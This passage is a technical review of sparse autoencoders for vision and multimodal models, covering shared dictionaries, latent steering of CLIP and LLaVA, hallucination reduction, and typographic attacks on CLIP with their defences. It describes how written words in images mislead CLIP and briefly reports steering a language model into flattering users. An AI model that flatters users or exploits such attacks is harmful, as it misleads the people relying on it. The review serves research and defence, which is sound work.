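Universal SAE leaves each encoder free to choose its own active latents. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, removed this freedom. Their main dictionary covers DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder, with one vector per picture or caption from each, 8,192 latents and 64 active at a time. For every latent, it adds up the scores from all three encoders before applying TopK:

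$$\mathcal{I} = \text{TopK}\Big(\sum_{i} h^{(i)}\Big), \qquad z^{(i)}_s = \begin{cases} \max\big(0, h^{(i)}_s\big) & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{I} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $h^{(i)}_s$ is model $i$'s score for latent $s$. Suppose only one latent may be active, and a photograph of a parrot and its caption give these scores for a parrot latent and a bird latent: 0.9 and 1.0 in DINOv2, 1.2 and 0.5 in CLIP's image encoder, and 0.8 and 0.2 in its text encoder. Left to itself, DINOv2 would activate the bird latent and the other two the parrot latent. The sums are 2.9 and 1.7, so all three use the parrot latent, each with its own value.

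Shared selection makes the models use the same latents but doesn't make their values interchangeable. SPARC's loss therefore also includes a cross-reconstruction term, in which each model's code has to rebuild every other model's activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i E^{(i \to i)} + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} E^{(i \to j)} ,$$

where $E^{(i \to j)}$ is the reconstruction error, normalized so that no model dominates because of its scale. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1.

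To measure agreement, they took the 50 test pictures that most activated a latent in each model and counted the labels on them. If label $\ell$ appears $m_\ell$ times for one model and $n_\ell$ times for another, the overlap of their two lists is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell} \min(m_\ell,\, n_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell} \max(m_\ell,\, n_\ell)} ,$$

a version of the Jaccard similarity that is 1 for identical lists. The table gives its average over latents and pairs of models. The last two columns show a different test, in which a picture's CLIP code has to find the DINOv2 code of the same picture, or the code of its caption, among the test pictures of Open Images, a large labelled photo collection. They give the percentage of searches in which the right one came first.

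| Selection of latents | Cross-reconstruction | Label overlap | CLIP image to DINOv2 | CLIP image to caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 0.80 | 35.2 | 3.4 |
| Shared | No | 0.73 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 | 36.6 | 1.1 |
| Separate | No | 0.17 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Shared selection alone gives an overlap of 0.73, compared with the headline result of 0.80. A latent can be active only on pictures for which the summed scores selected it, and these pictures are the same for DINOv2 and the two CLIP encoders. With 64 of 8,192 latents active per picture, the average latent has fewer than 900 candidate pictures among more than 100,000 in the test set. If these mostly show buses, every model's top 50 will too, even if the models rank them in different orders. Shared selection also ensures that hardly any latent is active in one model but dead in another.

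In the search test, however, shared selection without cross-reconstruction found the right DINOv2 code in only 7.8% of searches. With cross-reconstruction, separate selection did slightly better than shared selection, although its label overlap was only 0.26. The test appears to encode each model's activations on their own, since two codes with the same 64 active latents would otherwise be very easy to match. It therefore measures agreement that the selection rule can't impose. By this measure, cross-reconstruction accounts for most of the agreement between the two image encoders, while both cross-reconstruction and shared selection help match images with captions.

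The bottom row also gives a chance level for the overlap. Nothing aligns the numbering of its three dictionaries, yet they overlap by 0.17, presumably because labels for people and other common things appear everywhere. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report only slightly more for Universal SAE, 0.22. However, their version of Universal SAE also reconstructed DINOv2's own activations with an R² of only 0.11, whereas Thasarathan and colleagues reached 0.77 with image tokens. Their version may have been poorly suited to this data, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.22 is weak evidence of a difference between the two methods.

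SPARC reconstructed DINOv2's features with an R² of 0.56 from CLIP's image code and 0.41 from the caption's code, compared with 0.69 from DINOv2's own code. The strong cross-model scores may be partly due to how SPARC defines these codes. The target model helps choose which latents are active, so the source model's code can already contain information from the target. Encoding the source alone would remove this advantage.

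Sharing also becomes harder as models are added. With ten image and text encoders, R² for rebuilding DINOv2 from its own code fell to 0.38. Swin, another image transformer, had an R² of −1.57 in a dictionary shared with DINOv2 and the ViT, which is far worse than predicting the mean. However, it reached 0.58 in a dictionary for five image encoders.

### A dictionary with shared and private parts

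In Universal SAE and SPARC, a latent still has a separate decoder direction for each model. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to give all the models one set of directions, plus a private set for whatever is peculiar to each. A fixed random matrix first maps each model's activation to 768 numbers, and a single encoder then turns it into a code with at most 32 of 6,144 latents active. A learned gate $g_s$ between 0 and 1 divides each latent between the two parts:

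$$\hat v^{(i)} = D^{\text{shared}}\big(g \odot z^{(i)}\big) + D^{\text{private}}_i\big((1-g) \odot z^{(i)}\big) ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A penalty pushes every gate towards 0 or 1. Two further terms reward the shared part for reconstructing the activations unaided, and reward the models for activating the same shared latents with similar values.

For the three encoders that Thasarathan and colleagues used, the full dictionary reached an average R² of 0.60, and the shared part alone reached 0.54. Zhu and Luo compare the 0.54 with SPARC's 0.41 for reconstruction across models, but SPARC reconstructs a model's activation from another model's code, whereas the 0.54 comes from reconstructing each model's activation from its own code. A shared dictionary could score well on the latter by using some latents for the ViT and others for DINOv2.

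The three models' codes must differ considerably. If their shared codes were identical, the shared dictionary would output the same vector for each model, and the best such vector would be the average of their activations. After independent random projections, the three activations for a patch are nearly perpendicular. The average of three perpendicular vectors of equal length accounts for only a third of each one's squared length, so R² could not be much above 0.33. Good reconstruction with one set of directions therefore conflicts with full agreement between the codes. When Zhu and Luo varied the weights, rewarding reconstruction by the shared part weakened matching across models, and rewarding agreement worsened reconstruction.

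Their matching results fit this explanation. In a version with four encoders, a search of 5,000 pictures using one model's shared reconstruction of a picture found another model's version of the same picture 3% of the time. That is about 150 times the chance rate, but much too low for the models to be using a common description of each picture. The dictionary's main contribution is its explicit private part, which holds model-specific content that would otherwise be forced into the shared latents.

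A linear classifier on the shared reconstructions reached 86% on ImageNet, compared with an average of 76% for the three encoders' projected activations. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 86% appears to come from combining all three encoders, and the ViT alone reached 85%.

### Imposed and discovered agreement

All these losses reward agreement, so finding agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the encoders represent the same concepts. Li makes this point by describing Universal SAE's concepts as aligned "by construction". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, demonstrated this bias toward shared concepts on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving latents for each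 model helped the crosscoders recover more of the exclusive concepts, but usually also produced more false ones.

A latent can also lower the cross-reconstruction loss without representing the same concept in both models. If cows usually stand on grass, a DINOv2 latent for grass helps predict SigLIP's whole-image activation for a picture of cows. The joint loss may then assign the same latent index to grass in DINOv2 and cows in SigLIP. Pictures of cows indoors and of empty meadows would show whether this has happened.

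One encoder's activations are easy to predict from another's, even without a dictionary. Zhu and Luo trained a linear layer directly on the projected activations to match pictures across models, and it ranked the right picture first 96% of the time. Predicting one model's activations from another's is therefore not enough to justify a shared dictionary.

A useful control is to shuffle the pairs during training, so that DINOv2's activation for one picture is paired with SigLIP's for another. Any overlap that remains must come from the method. SPARC's label overlap would probably stay high, because shared selection limits every model to the same candidate pictures whatever the training pairs were, but overlap in the search test should fall to chance.

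A held-out model is a harder test because its activations had no influence on the dictionary. Zhu and Luo froze their encoder, gate and shared dictionary and applied them to CLIP, but they also trained a new linear adapter and a private dictionary for it. The shared part alone reached an R² of 0.48 to 0.50, and the whole dictionary reached 0.83. The 0.83 is higher than the 0.71 they give as an upper bound from single-model dictionaries, which suggests that the adapter made the activations easier to reconstruct. Training the same adapter with a random shared dictionary would show how much of the shared part's R² depends on concepts learned from the other encoders.

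Jiralerspong and Bricken tested a held-out direction rather than a held-out model. Without using the crosscoder, they found a vector that makes the language model Llama flatter its users. They then translated it through the shared latents into Qwen, which also became flattering. The crosscoder was not trained to make that particular translation, so the result is better evidence of a common meaning than co-firing is. An equivalent test for images would be to find a direction for striped fur in DINOv2, translate it into SigLIP, and check whether it has the same effect there.

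The cleanest evidence comes from training on each model separately and matching the results afterwards. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, did this for 162 vision models, although not with sparse autoencoders. For each model, they measured how similar the activations were for every pair among 22,248 object pictures, and broke the resulting table of similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions. They then paired dimensions one to one between models and averaged the squared cosine similarities of the pairs. To estimate the chance level, they shuffled the order of the pictures in one model and repeated the comparison.

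After this correction, a dimension's score ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while independent runs on the same model typically reached 0.84. Noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored near zero. So some agreement between vision models is real and comes from training, but much of each model's structure doesn't recur in the others. When people looked at the top pictures for a sample of the dimensions, they found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal ones and only 4% of the most universal.

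Thasarathan and colleagues linked universality to importance, but Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (a median of 0.08 within models) between how widely a dimension recurred and how much it contributed to its model's similarities. The methods differ, and Mahner and colleagues' 50 dimensions are far coarser than Universal SAE's 6,144 latents. Still, we would expect the results to differ in this way if joint training and the effect of frequency produce much of the link in Universal SAE.

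The same approach would work for sparse autoencoders. Researchers could train several dictionaries on each encoder with different random seeds, pair latents by their activations on new pictures, and compare the matches between encoders with the matches between seeds of one encoder. The matches between seeds would give the ceiling, and the matches on shuffled pictures would give the floor. Li's experiments within a single encoder show that the floor can be clear, since no pair passed the ablation test when the second dictionary had random decoder directions.

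### Encoders trained without text

DINOv2 was trained without captions or labels, which makes any latent it shares with CLIP's text encoder especially interesting. SPARC's DINOv2 codes carry much of what captions describe. With dictionaries trained on COCO, searching with a picture's DINOv2 code retrieved the right caption 34.7% of the time, not far below the 42.1% for CLIP's image code. But SPARC learned this link from captioned pictures, so the result shows that a linear encoder can extract caption-like content from DINOv2's activations, not that DINOv2 already divides pictures into the concepts that words name.

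The agreement that Mahner and colleagues found doesn't seem to depend on captions either. Among nine models trained on the same pictures, the dimensions were somewhat less universal in those trained with captions alone than in those trained without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few models, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect of language. Together with the latents for whales and woodwind instruments that Olson and colleagues found in DINOv2, this result suggests that models can learn many object categories from pictures alone.

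Captions may still add something. Using separate dictionaries, Stevens and colleagues found a latent for Brazil in CLIP and no good counterpart in DINOv2. A dictionary trained jointly on both models would be a poor test of this difference, because the loss would reward the dictionary's encoder for DINOv2 for activating CLIP's Brazil latent on beaches and flags, even if DINOv2 itself doesn't group them.

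SPARC can also use text to locate objects in an image through DINOv2's features. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues multiplied DINOv2's code for an image by the code for a word and traced which patches contributed most to the result. On COCO, the resulting maps had an average overlap of 0.143 with the outlines of the named objects, compared with 0.157 for maps from CLIP's own image–text similarity. Much of this overlap may come from finding the most prominent object in the picture. In a bedroom scene, the words "wall", "lamps" and "pillows" all produced nearly the same map, centred on the bed, and in another example the word "grass" mainly highlighted a dog. CLIP's maps highlighted the right regions in both cases. The shared code seems to preserve the main subject of a picture better than the distinctions between its parts.

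## Changing latents to test what they do

The images that activate a latent most strongly only show what it correlates with. If most training pictures of pencils also contain paper, a latent for paper may have pencils in nearly all of its top images. Even a latent that does respond to pencils may not affect the output, because later layers may not use its direction. To find out what a latent does, researchers change its value, leave the other latents alone and see how the model's output changes.

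### The procedure and its built-in error

The basic procedure is the one that Stevens and colleagues used to suppress latents for feathers: encode the activation $v$ as a code $z$, set latent $s$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and let the model run on from there. Without their correction for reconstruction error, the model receives

$$v' = v + (\alpha - z_s)\,d_s + (\hat v - v) .$$

The second term is the intended change. The third is the reconstruction error, which is present even if nobody edits a latent.

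In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the L1 penalty shrinks the phone latent from 2 to 1.8. The autoencoder therefore reconstructs a picture of a phone as (1.44, 1.08) instead of (1.6, 1.2), even before any edit. If a study measures the latent's effect by comparing the edited model with the untouched one, the measured effect includes this loss.

Reconstruction can lower accuracy substantially. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the final CLS token of CLIP ViT-B/32 with its reconstruction and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.2% on CIFAR-100, from 51.8% to 48.1% on a dataset of bird species, and from 56.6% to 36.3% on a smaller version of ImageNet.

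One control is to compare the edited model with the model running on unedited reconstructions. Another is to add the reconstruction error back, as Stevens and colleagues did. Adding the error back works well when raising a latent but can make suppression incomplete. In the example, setting the phone latent to zero and adding the error back leaves (0.16, 0.12), which still points in the phone direction.

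### Steering LLaVA through its image encoder

Pach and colleagues used this procedure to change what LLaVA-1.5-7b writes by editing only its image encoder. They trained a Matryoshka dictionary with 65,536 latents on image tokens from layer 22 of CLIP and inserted it between the encoder and the connector. They then set one latent to the same value on every image token, leaving the language model and the user's question unchanged.

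In one example, LLaVA received a blank white picture and a request for a short love poem. The original poem mentioned the colour white. As the researchers increased the value of a latent for pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils, and at the highest values it was only about pencils. Latents for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows changed the titles of invented scientific articles in the same way.

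Setting latents to negative values suppressed concepts. One photograph showed knives and strawberries on a cutting board, and another showed a laptop beside a holder full of pencils. As the researchers lowered the knife and laptop latents, LLaVA first mistook the knives for wooden utensils and the laptop for a computer monitor, then left them out. It still described the strawberries and the pencil holder correctly. Latents in this dictionary are never negative on their own, so a negative value both removes the concept and pushes the image tokens in the opposite direction.

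To measure the effect over many latents, they set one latent at a time to 100 and asked LLaVA for one word naming what the picture showed. They then used CLIP to measure the similarity between that word and the 16 images that most activated the latent. The first test used the white picture and the first 1,000 latents, and the second used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and the first 10 latents.

| Words and images compared | White picture | ImageNet pictures |
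|---|---|---|
| Answer without steering, latent's images | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| Answer with steering, latent's images | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| Random class name, class image | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Correct class name, class image | 0.283 | 0.283 |

Steering raised the similarity by about half the distance between random and correct labels. On the white picture, part of the rise could come from LLaVA naming any object instead of a colour. That can't explain the ImageNet result, where the unsteered answers presumably named objects already, but that result covers only 10 latents. The 1,000 latents in the first test all belong to the first of the dictionary's nested groups, which training pushes towards broad concepts, so they aren't a random sample.

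The study does not compare its steering with any other method. The obvious baseline is to raise one of the encoder's own neurons and compare the answer with that neuron's top images. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much any change of that size affects the answer. A difference-of-means vector would be a harder test. It is the average activation for pictures with pencils minus the average for pictures without them, so it needs labelled pictures but no dictionary. If it inserted pencils equally well, the dictionary would steer no more precisely, but it would still have the advantage of finding the direction without labels.

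### How many latents can steer CLIP?

Joseph and colleagues compared latents with neurons directly in CLIP ViT-B/32. They had CLIP match each picture with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which gives a probability for every word. Then they set one latent to a high value on all patches and measured how the probabilities changed. If $P_i(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ for picture $i$ before the change and $\tilde P_i(w)$ the probability after it, the latent's steerability, averaged over $N$ pictures, is

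$$S_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{w} \big(\tilde P_i(w) - P_i(w)\big)^2 .$$

A latent scores about 1 if it moves nearly all the probability to one word, and about $1/n$ if it spreads the probability evenly over $n$ words.

With a cut-off of 0.10, 1,322 of 12,000 latents (about 11%) at layer 11 were steerable. Around 100 of these moved all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". In the deeper layers, typically 10–15% of latents were steerable, and the share was similar for neurons. But the dictionary has 49,152 latents, while the layer has only 768 neurons. In a sample of a quarter of each at layer 11, the latents could steer toward about 550 words and the neurons toward about 50.

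The latents reached more words because there were more of them. The sample had 64 times as many latents as neurons, but the latents reached only 11 times as many words, so an average neuron reached more words than an average latent. A set of 12,000 random directions would probably also reach more words than 192 neurons, but the comparison does not include such a set.

Layer 11 is also the last layer, so almost no computation remains before CLIP compares the picture with the words. When the latent is set to 150, as the researchers did, its direction probably outweighs everything else in the vector. The result would then mostly show which words lie closest to that direction after the final projection, much as Rao and colleagues' method of naming latents does. Steering at an earlier layer is a better test of how the model uses a latent.

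A latent with a high score can still have more than one meaning. Joseph and colleagues point out that a latent promoting "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as high as one promoting two related words. Conversely, a latent for helicopters scored lower than it might have because it divided its effect between words such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

As a remedy, they suggest measuring the average distance of the promoted words from the mean of the whole vocabulary, but this cannot detect the problem. Every word embedding has length 1, so if the mean is near zero, as their justification assumes, every latent scores about 1. The length of the promoted words' average embedding would work better. It is 1 when the embeddings all point in the same direction and 0.71 for two perpendicular embeddings with equal weight.

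### Removing hair colour and backgrounds

The same researchers tested whether deleting latents can stop CLIP from relying on a misleading cue. In one test, CLIP classified celebrities in photographs as male or female, and the misleading cue was blond hair. In the other, it classified birds in artificial pictures as waterbirds or landbirds, and the cue was the background, which showed water or land. The researchers measured accuracy on the group CLIP classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

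For each layer, they set to zero the latents whose average activation was higher on pictures with the cue than on pictures without it by at least a threshold. They chose the threshold on separate validation pictures under two rules. Under the strict rule, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy, while under the relaxed rule, they allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to 4%. The table gives the best worst-group accuracy at any layer, in per cent.

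| Task and rule | No change | Latents | Neurons | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, strict | 77.8 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| Hair colour, relaxed | 77.8 | 86.7 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| Backgrounds, strict | 22.4 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Backgrounds, relaxed | 22.4 | 36.6 | 22.4 | 22.6 |

Latents did better than neurons in every row, but the strict gains are small. All the hair-colour figures are multiples of 1/180, so the worst group apparently contained 180 pictures, and the rise from 77.8% to 81.1% is six pictures. The figure for latents is also the best of up to five dictionaries per layer, while neurons were tried once per layer. The relaxed results are harder to explain by chance, particularly the 14-point gain on backgrounds.

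The random control is weaker than it looks because only a small share of latents are active on any picture, so deleting random ones usually changes nothing. Deleting random active latents with the same total activation would be a fairer control. The tests also omit the simplest alternative, which is to compute a difference-of-means vector from the pictures the method already needs labelled for the cue, and remove that single direction from CLIP's activations.

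### Simpler steering vectors

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, made the most direct comparison in assistants. They studied Idefics3 and two sizes of PaliGemma 2, and took all their vectors from the text-only language models these assistants are based on. For each skill, such as counting, they collected sentences containing a relevant word.

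Their mean-shift vector is the average activation on the relevant words minus the average on other words in the same sentences. To get a vector from the sparse autoencoder, they found the latents most active on the relevant words, had a language model discard those with unsuitable descriptions, and averaged the decoder directions of the rest. They took a third vector from a linear probe, a classifier trained to separate the two groups of words. They also tried 30 written prompts and kept the best.

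The researchers chose the layer and strength using one benchmark, then tested the vectors on five other datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three assistants.

| Dataset | Prompt | Probe | Sparse autoencoder | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions, What'sUp A | +0.2 | +6.3 | +7.5 | +6.3 |
| Object positions, What'sUp B | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +3.8 |
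| Object localization, BLINK | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.8 | +3.8 |
| Counting, CLEVR | +2.7 | +9.9 | +16.9 | +19.6 |
| Counting, Super-CLEVR | +0.9 | +1.5 | +1.9 | +4.3 |
| Average | +1.0 | +3.9 | +6.0 | +7.6 |

Mean shift did better than the sparse autoencoder on four of the five datasets, and in 10 of the 15 combinations of assistant and dataset. It also takes much less compute, since it needs no dictionary. The autoencoder still beat prompting and the probe, so its directions were useful. Because each autoencoder vector averages several latents, the experiment compares ways of making a steering vector and does not test what any one latent means.

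An earlier demonstration in the same paper is closer to such a test. Gan and colleagues gave PaliGemma 2 a yellow-orange picture and added the text-trained direction for "red" to its image tokens. As they increased the strength, the most probable colour changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The intermediate orange suggests that the direction changes the model's representation of the picture's colour, rather than only raising the probability of the word "red".

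Chatzoudis and colleagues found the two approaches about equally accurate in CLIP. For each test picture, they retrieved 50 similar training pictures and split them into those in the likely class and the rest. One method took the difference between the two groups' average CLIP embeddings, and the other took the difference between their average sparse codes and decoded it. With labels predicted by CLIP, average accuracy over three datasets and two encoders was 68.1% for plain embeddings and 69.2% for sparse codes. With the true labels, it was 74.7% for plain embeddings and 73.8% for sparse codes.

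The similarity is unsurprising because the decoder is linear. If $\bar z^+$ and $\bar z^-$ are the two groups' average codes, and $\bar v^+_{\text{rec}}$ and $\bar v^-_{\text{rec}}$ their average reconstructions, then

$$W_{\text{dec}}\big(\bar z^{+} - \bar z^{-}\big) = \bar v^{+}_{\text{rec}} - \bar v^{-}_{\text{rec}} .$$

Steering with the sparse codes is therefore difference-of-means steering on reconstructed embeddings. With a perfect dictionary, the two directions would be identical.

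Their main method amplifies all of a picture's active latents and adds the resulting change to the original embedding, without needing groups of pictures. This raised ViT-B/32's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points on the same three datasets. They show that, apart from reconstruction error, the method amounts to moving the embedding away from the average embedding. That move doesn't require a dictionary, and the main comparison has no baseline that makes it without one, so the gain is not evidence that individual latents matter.

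Results for text-only models also vary. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), difference-of-means vectors scored 84.5 out of 100 at making a language model answer in the intended language, while vectors from sparse autoencoders scored 42.3. The paper notes that the two methods used different layers, so the sparse autoencoders may not be the cause of the gap. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that a single well-chosen latent did better than the difference of means on mathematics and equally well on following instructions.

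### Reducing false reports of objects

Assistants sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture, an error researchers call object hallucination. In *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, Hua, He and colleagues (2025) looked for latents related to this error in Zhang and colleagues' dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They picked the latent whose activity was most skewed toward words for absent objects and the one most skewed toward words for objects in the picture. Together, the two latents classified new examples correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

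They then added the second latent's direction to the image tokens and subtracted the first latent's direction from the tokens of the answer. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 29.6% to 25.2% in LLaVA-NeXT, from 49.4% to 41.1% in LLaVA-1.5, and from 45.4% to 38.5% in InstructBLIP, another assistant. Reversing the directions raised the share in all three.

Hua and colleagues take the success in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP as evidence that the directions generalize. It could equally suggest that the effect doesn't depend on what the directions mean, because the language models in these assistants were trained separately from LLaVA-NeXT's, and there is no reason to expect the same vector to represent the same concept in each. The added vectors were also up to 80% as long as a token's own vector, and a change that large could make an assistant more cautious whatever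 the direction means. The effect of reversing the signs is evidence against a purely general disturbance, but a random direction might also help with one sign and harm with the other. The study compares its method only with changes to how the assistant chooses words, not with random or difference-of-means directions.

A low count of false objects can also be a sign that the model has been damaged. At a higher strength, only 0.8% of InstructBLIP's captions mentioned an absent object, but 22% of all the objects its captions mentioned were absent, so most captions must have named almost no objects. Even at the chosen strength, LLaVA-NeXT's score for detail on a separate test fell from 6.0 to 5.3 out of 10.

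Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, worked on the image encoder instead. They encoded a picture and a noisy copy of it, and strengthened the latents that the noise had weakened. If $z$ is the code of the original picture and $z'$ is the code of the noisy copy, the new code is $z + \lambda(z - z')$. They left ten latents unchanged because these were active on every picture. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 55.1% to 51.2%. Several existing methods that don't use a dictionary did slightly better. The best of them reached 49.6%, and adding the latent edit to it lowered the share to 48.2%.

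Because the decoder is linear, decoding the new code gives the picture's reconstruction plus $\lambda$ times the difference between the two reconstructions, apart from the ten excluded latents. A simpler baseline here would also be to add the difference between the original activations directly. Excluding the ten latents requires a dictionary, but the exclusion accounted for only 1.2 of the 3.9 points.

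Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, also reduced hallucination, using latents identified by a test of object presence. *NeuronEye* (2026) criticizes both this method and that of Hua and colleagues for applying the same latents whatever the user asks. *Revis* (2026) reports that a simpler vector, the difference between factual and hallucinated activations, quickly damaged general performance at high strength, and that removing the part related to language habits reduced the damage.

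### When steering shows that a latent means one thing

Suppose a decoder direction is 0.8 times a pencil direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular ruler direction. Raising the latent could make an assistant answer "pencil" every time, since a one-word answer includes only the strongest concept. The latent would look monosemantic although it also represents rulers. Measuring the probabilities of many words, or asking about rulers, would reveal the second concept.

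Steering is evidence that a latent has a single meaning if it has the effect that the latent's top images predict and changes little else. A good test would show a judge the steered answer and the top images of several latents, and ask which latent the researchers had changed. The steered values should stay within the range that the latent reaches on real images, because very large values can produce effects that never occur in normal use. Lowering the latent should also remove the concept where it is present and leave other objects alone. Pach and colleagues' knife example meets this last condition, but it is a selected case. If steering a latent improves a benchmark score or reduces false object reports without passing such tests, the result shows only that the latent's direction has an effect.

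A failure to steer is equally hard to interpret. Deleting a latent may change nothing because a near-duplicate carries the same information, or because the model has already copied the information to other tokens. Rajaram and colleagues found that LLaVA-NeXT hardly uses its image tokens after layer 12, so changing a latent on those tokens in later layers could have no effect, even if the latent has a clear meaning.

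## Written words, depicted objects and typographic attacks

Besides hair colour and backgrounds, words that appear in a picture can mislead CLIP, which may classify the picture by the word instead of the object. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), published two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, described neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to one subject in several forms. One responds to photographs and drawings of spiders and Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider". The best-known consequence, shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, is that CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod.

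A typographic attack misleads a model by adding text to an image. To test such attacks, Goh and colleagues wrote the same text at eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The word "trash" made "waste container" CLIP's top answer for 95.4% of them, although it covered less than 8% of the pixels. The word "shark" succeeded on 62.2%, and "$$$" made CLIP classify 36.4% as piggy banks. The researchers found the "trash" and "$$$" attacks by looking for neurons that respond to particular text. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one such neuron, which responds both to piggy banks and to "$$$".

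### Words in a picture and words in a caption

CLIP's image encoder processes a word painted on a sign, while its text encoder processes a caption. Goh and colleagues use "multimodal" to describe a neuron that responds to two kinds of image input, pictures of things and pictures of words.

Responding to both photographs of dogs and the painted word "dog" does not make a latent shared in the sense of the earlier sections, because both are images. If the latent never responds to captions, its modality score is 1. A dictionary trained on a middle layer of the image encoder never receives captions, so none of its latents can be shared in that sense.

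The two kinds of text are still connected. A typographic attack works because a picture of the word "iPod" ends up close to the text encoder's vector for "iPod". Training probably encourages this, since captions often repeat words visible in the picture. So a latent that looks shared because it responds to captions about pizza and to photographs of pizzeria signs may represent the written word and not the food. None of the counts of shared latents in the earlier sections controls for this. Blurring the text in the test photographs and counting again would show how many shared latents depend on it.

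### Finding and suppressing written-word latents

Joseph and colleagues looked for latents that respond to written words in the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. They took pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and added a misleading word to a copy of each. They selected latents by the rule they had used for hair colour and backgrounds, with a threshold of 1, then added every latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a selected latent. The final set contained 495 of 49,152 latents, about 1%.

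Setting these latents to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. The table shows the share of attacked pictures that CLIP classified correctly on three test sets, mostly of everyday objects with misleading labels. The next part of this section describes Defense-Prefix, a trained defence.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
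| Sparse autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The gain on Disentangling is large. On PAINT, which has only 110 pictures, the sparse autoencoder beats Defense-Prefix by about one picture and no defence by about four. Joseph and colleagues' claim to beat the previous best method depends on that one-picture lead.

The selection rule favours latents that respond to writing in general. If the added words are the 100 class names, each appears on about 1% of the copies. A latent that responds only to the word "tiger", with an activation of 5, would then raise the average by 0.05, far below the cut-off of 1. Yet removing a latent that every word activates equally should barely change CLIP's answer, because the removal shifts the scores of most class names by similar amounts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the second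 step, which can add latents for particular words. It can also add unrelated latents, since directions with a cosine similarity of 0.2 are 78 degrees apart. The paper gives results only for the combined set, so each step's contribution is unclear.

Like the tests on hair colour and backgrounds, this test has no difference-of-means baseline, and unlike them it has no comparison with neurons. The result shows that suppressing these latents works, but not that a dictionary is needed to find what to suppress.

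### Changing the class names instead of the picture

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, left the image encoder alone. They trained one new word vector and placed it before every class name, so that CLIP compares a picture with "a photo of a [prefix] dog". The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + 3\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p \,\Vert\, p_{\text{prefix}}\big) .$$

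The first is the usual classification loss on attacked pictures. The second measures how much the prefix changes the class probabilities for the original pictures, which keeps the class names close to their old meanings. Without the second loss, average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 55.4%. It fell only to 60.9% when both losses were used, and average accuracy on the three sets of real attacks rose from 46.8% to 64.5%.

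A small example shows why changing either the picture's embedding or the class names' vectors can stop a typographic attack. Suppose the labelled apple has the embedding 0.6 × apple object + 0.8 × "iPod" word. Each class name's vector is 0.7 × its object direction + 0.7 × its word direction, and all these directions are perpendicular. The picture's similarity is 0.42 to "apple" and 0.56 to "iPod", so CLIP answers "iPod". Deleting the word component from either the picture or the class names changes the similarities to 0.42 and 0, so CLIP answers "apple". The prefix has to do roughly the second of these. However, if the object and word directions for iPods overlap, either deletion also removes part of what identifies a real iPod.

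Defense-Prefix works without changing the image embedding, so the embedding must still contain a lot of information about the object. The two defences are also easy to combine, since Defense-Prefix edits the text side and the other edits the image side.

Figures from the two papers cannot be compared directly. Both used a ViT-B/32 encoder, but without a defense, Azuma and Matsui measured 47.2% accuracy on RTA-100, while Joseph and colleagues measured 66%. Azuma and Matsui reached only 58.0% even with the prefix. Different model weights, prompts or lists of possible answers could explain the gap.

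Azuma and Matsui also tested an older defence, a learned linear transformation of CLIP's output that separates spelling from visual content. It did nearly as well on the real attacks, at 63.6%, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary datasets to 49.5%. Crude methods of removing written words from the final embedding can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

### Blocking the heads that carry words

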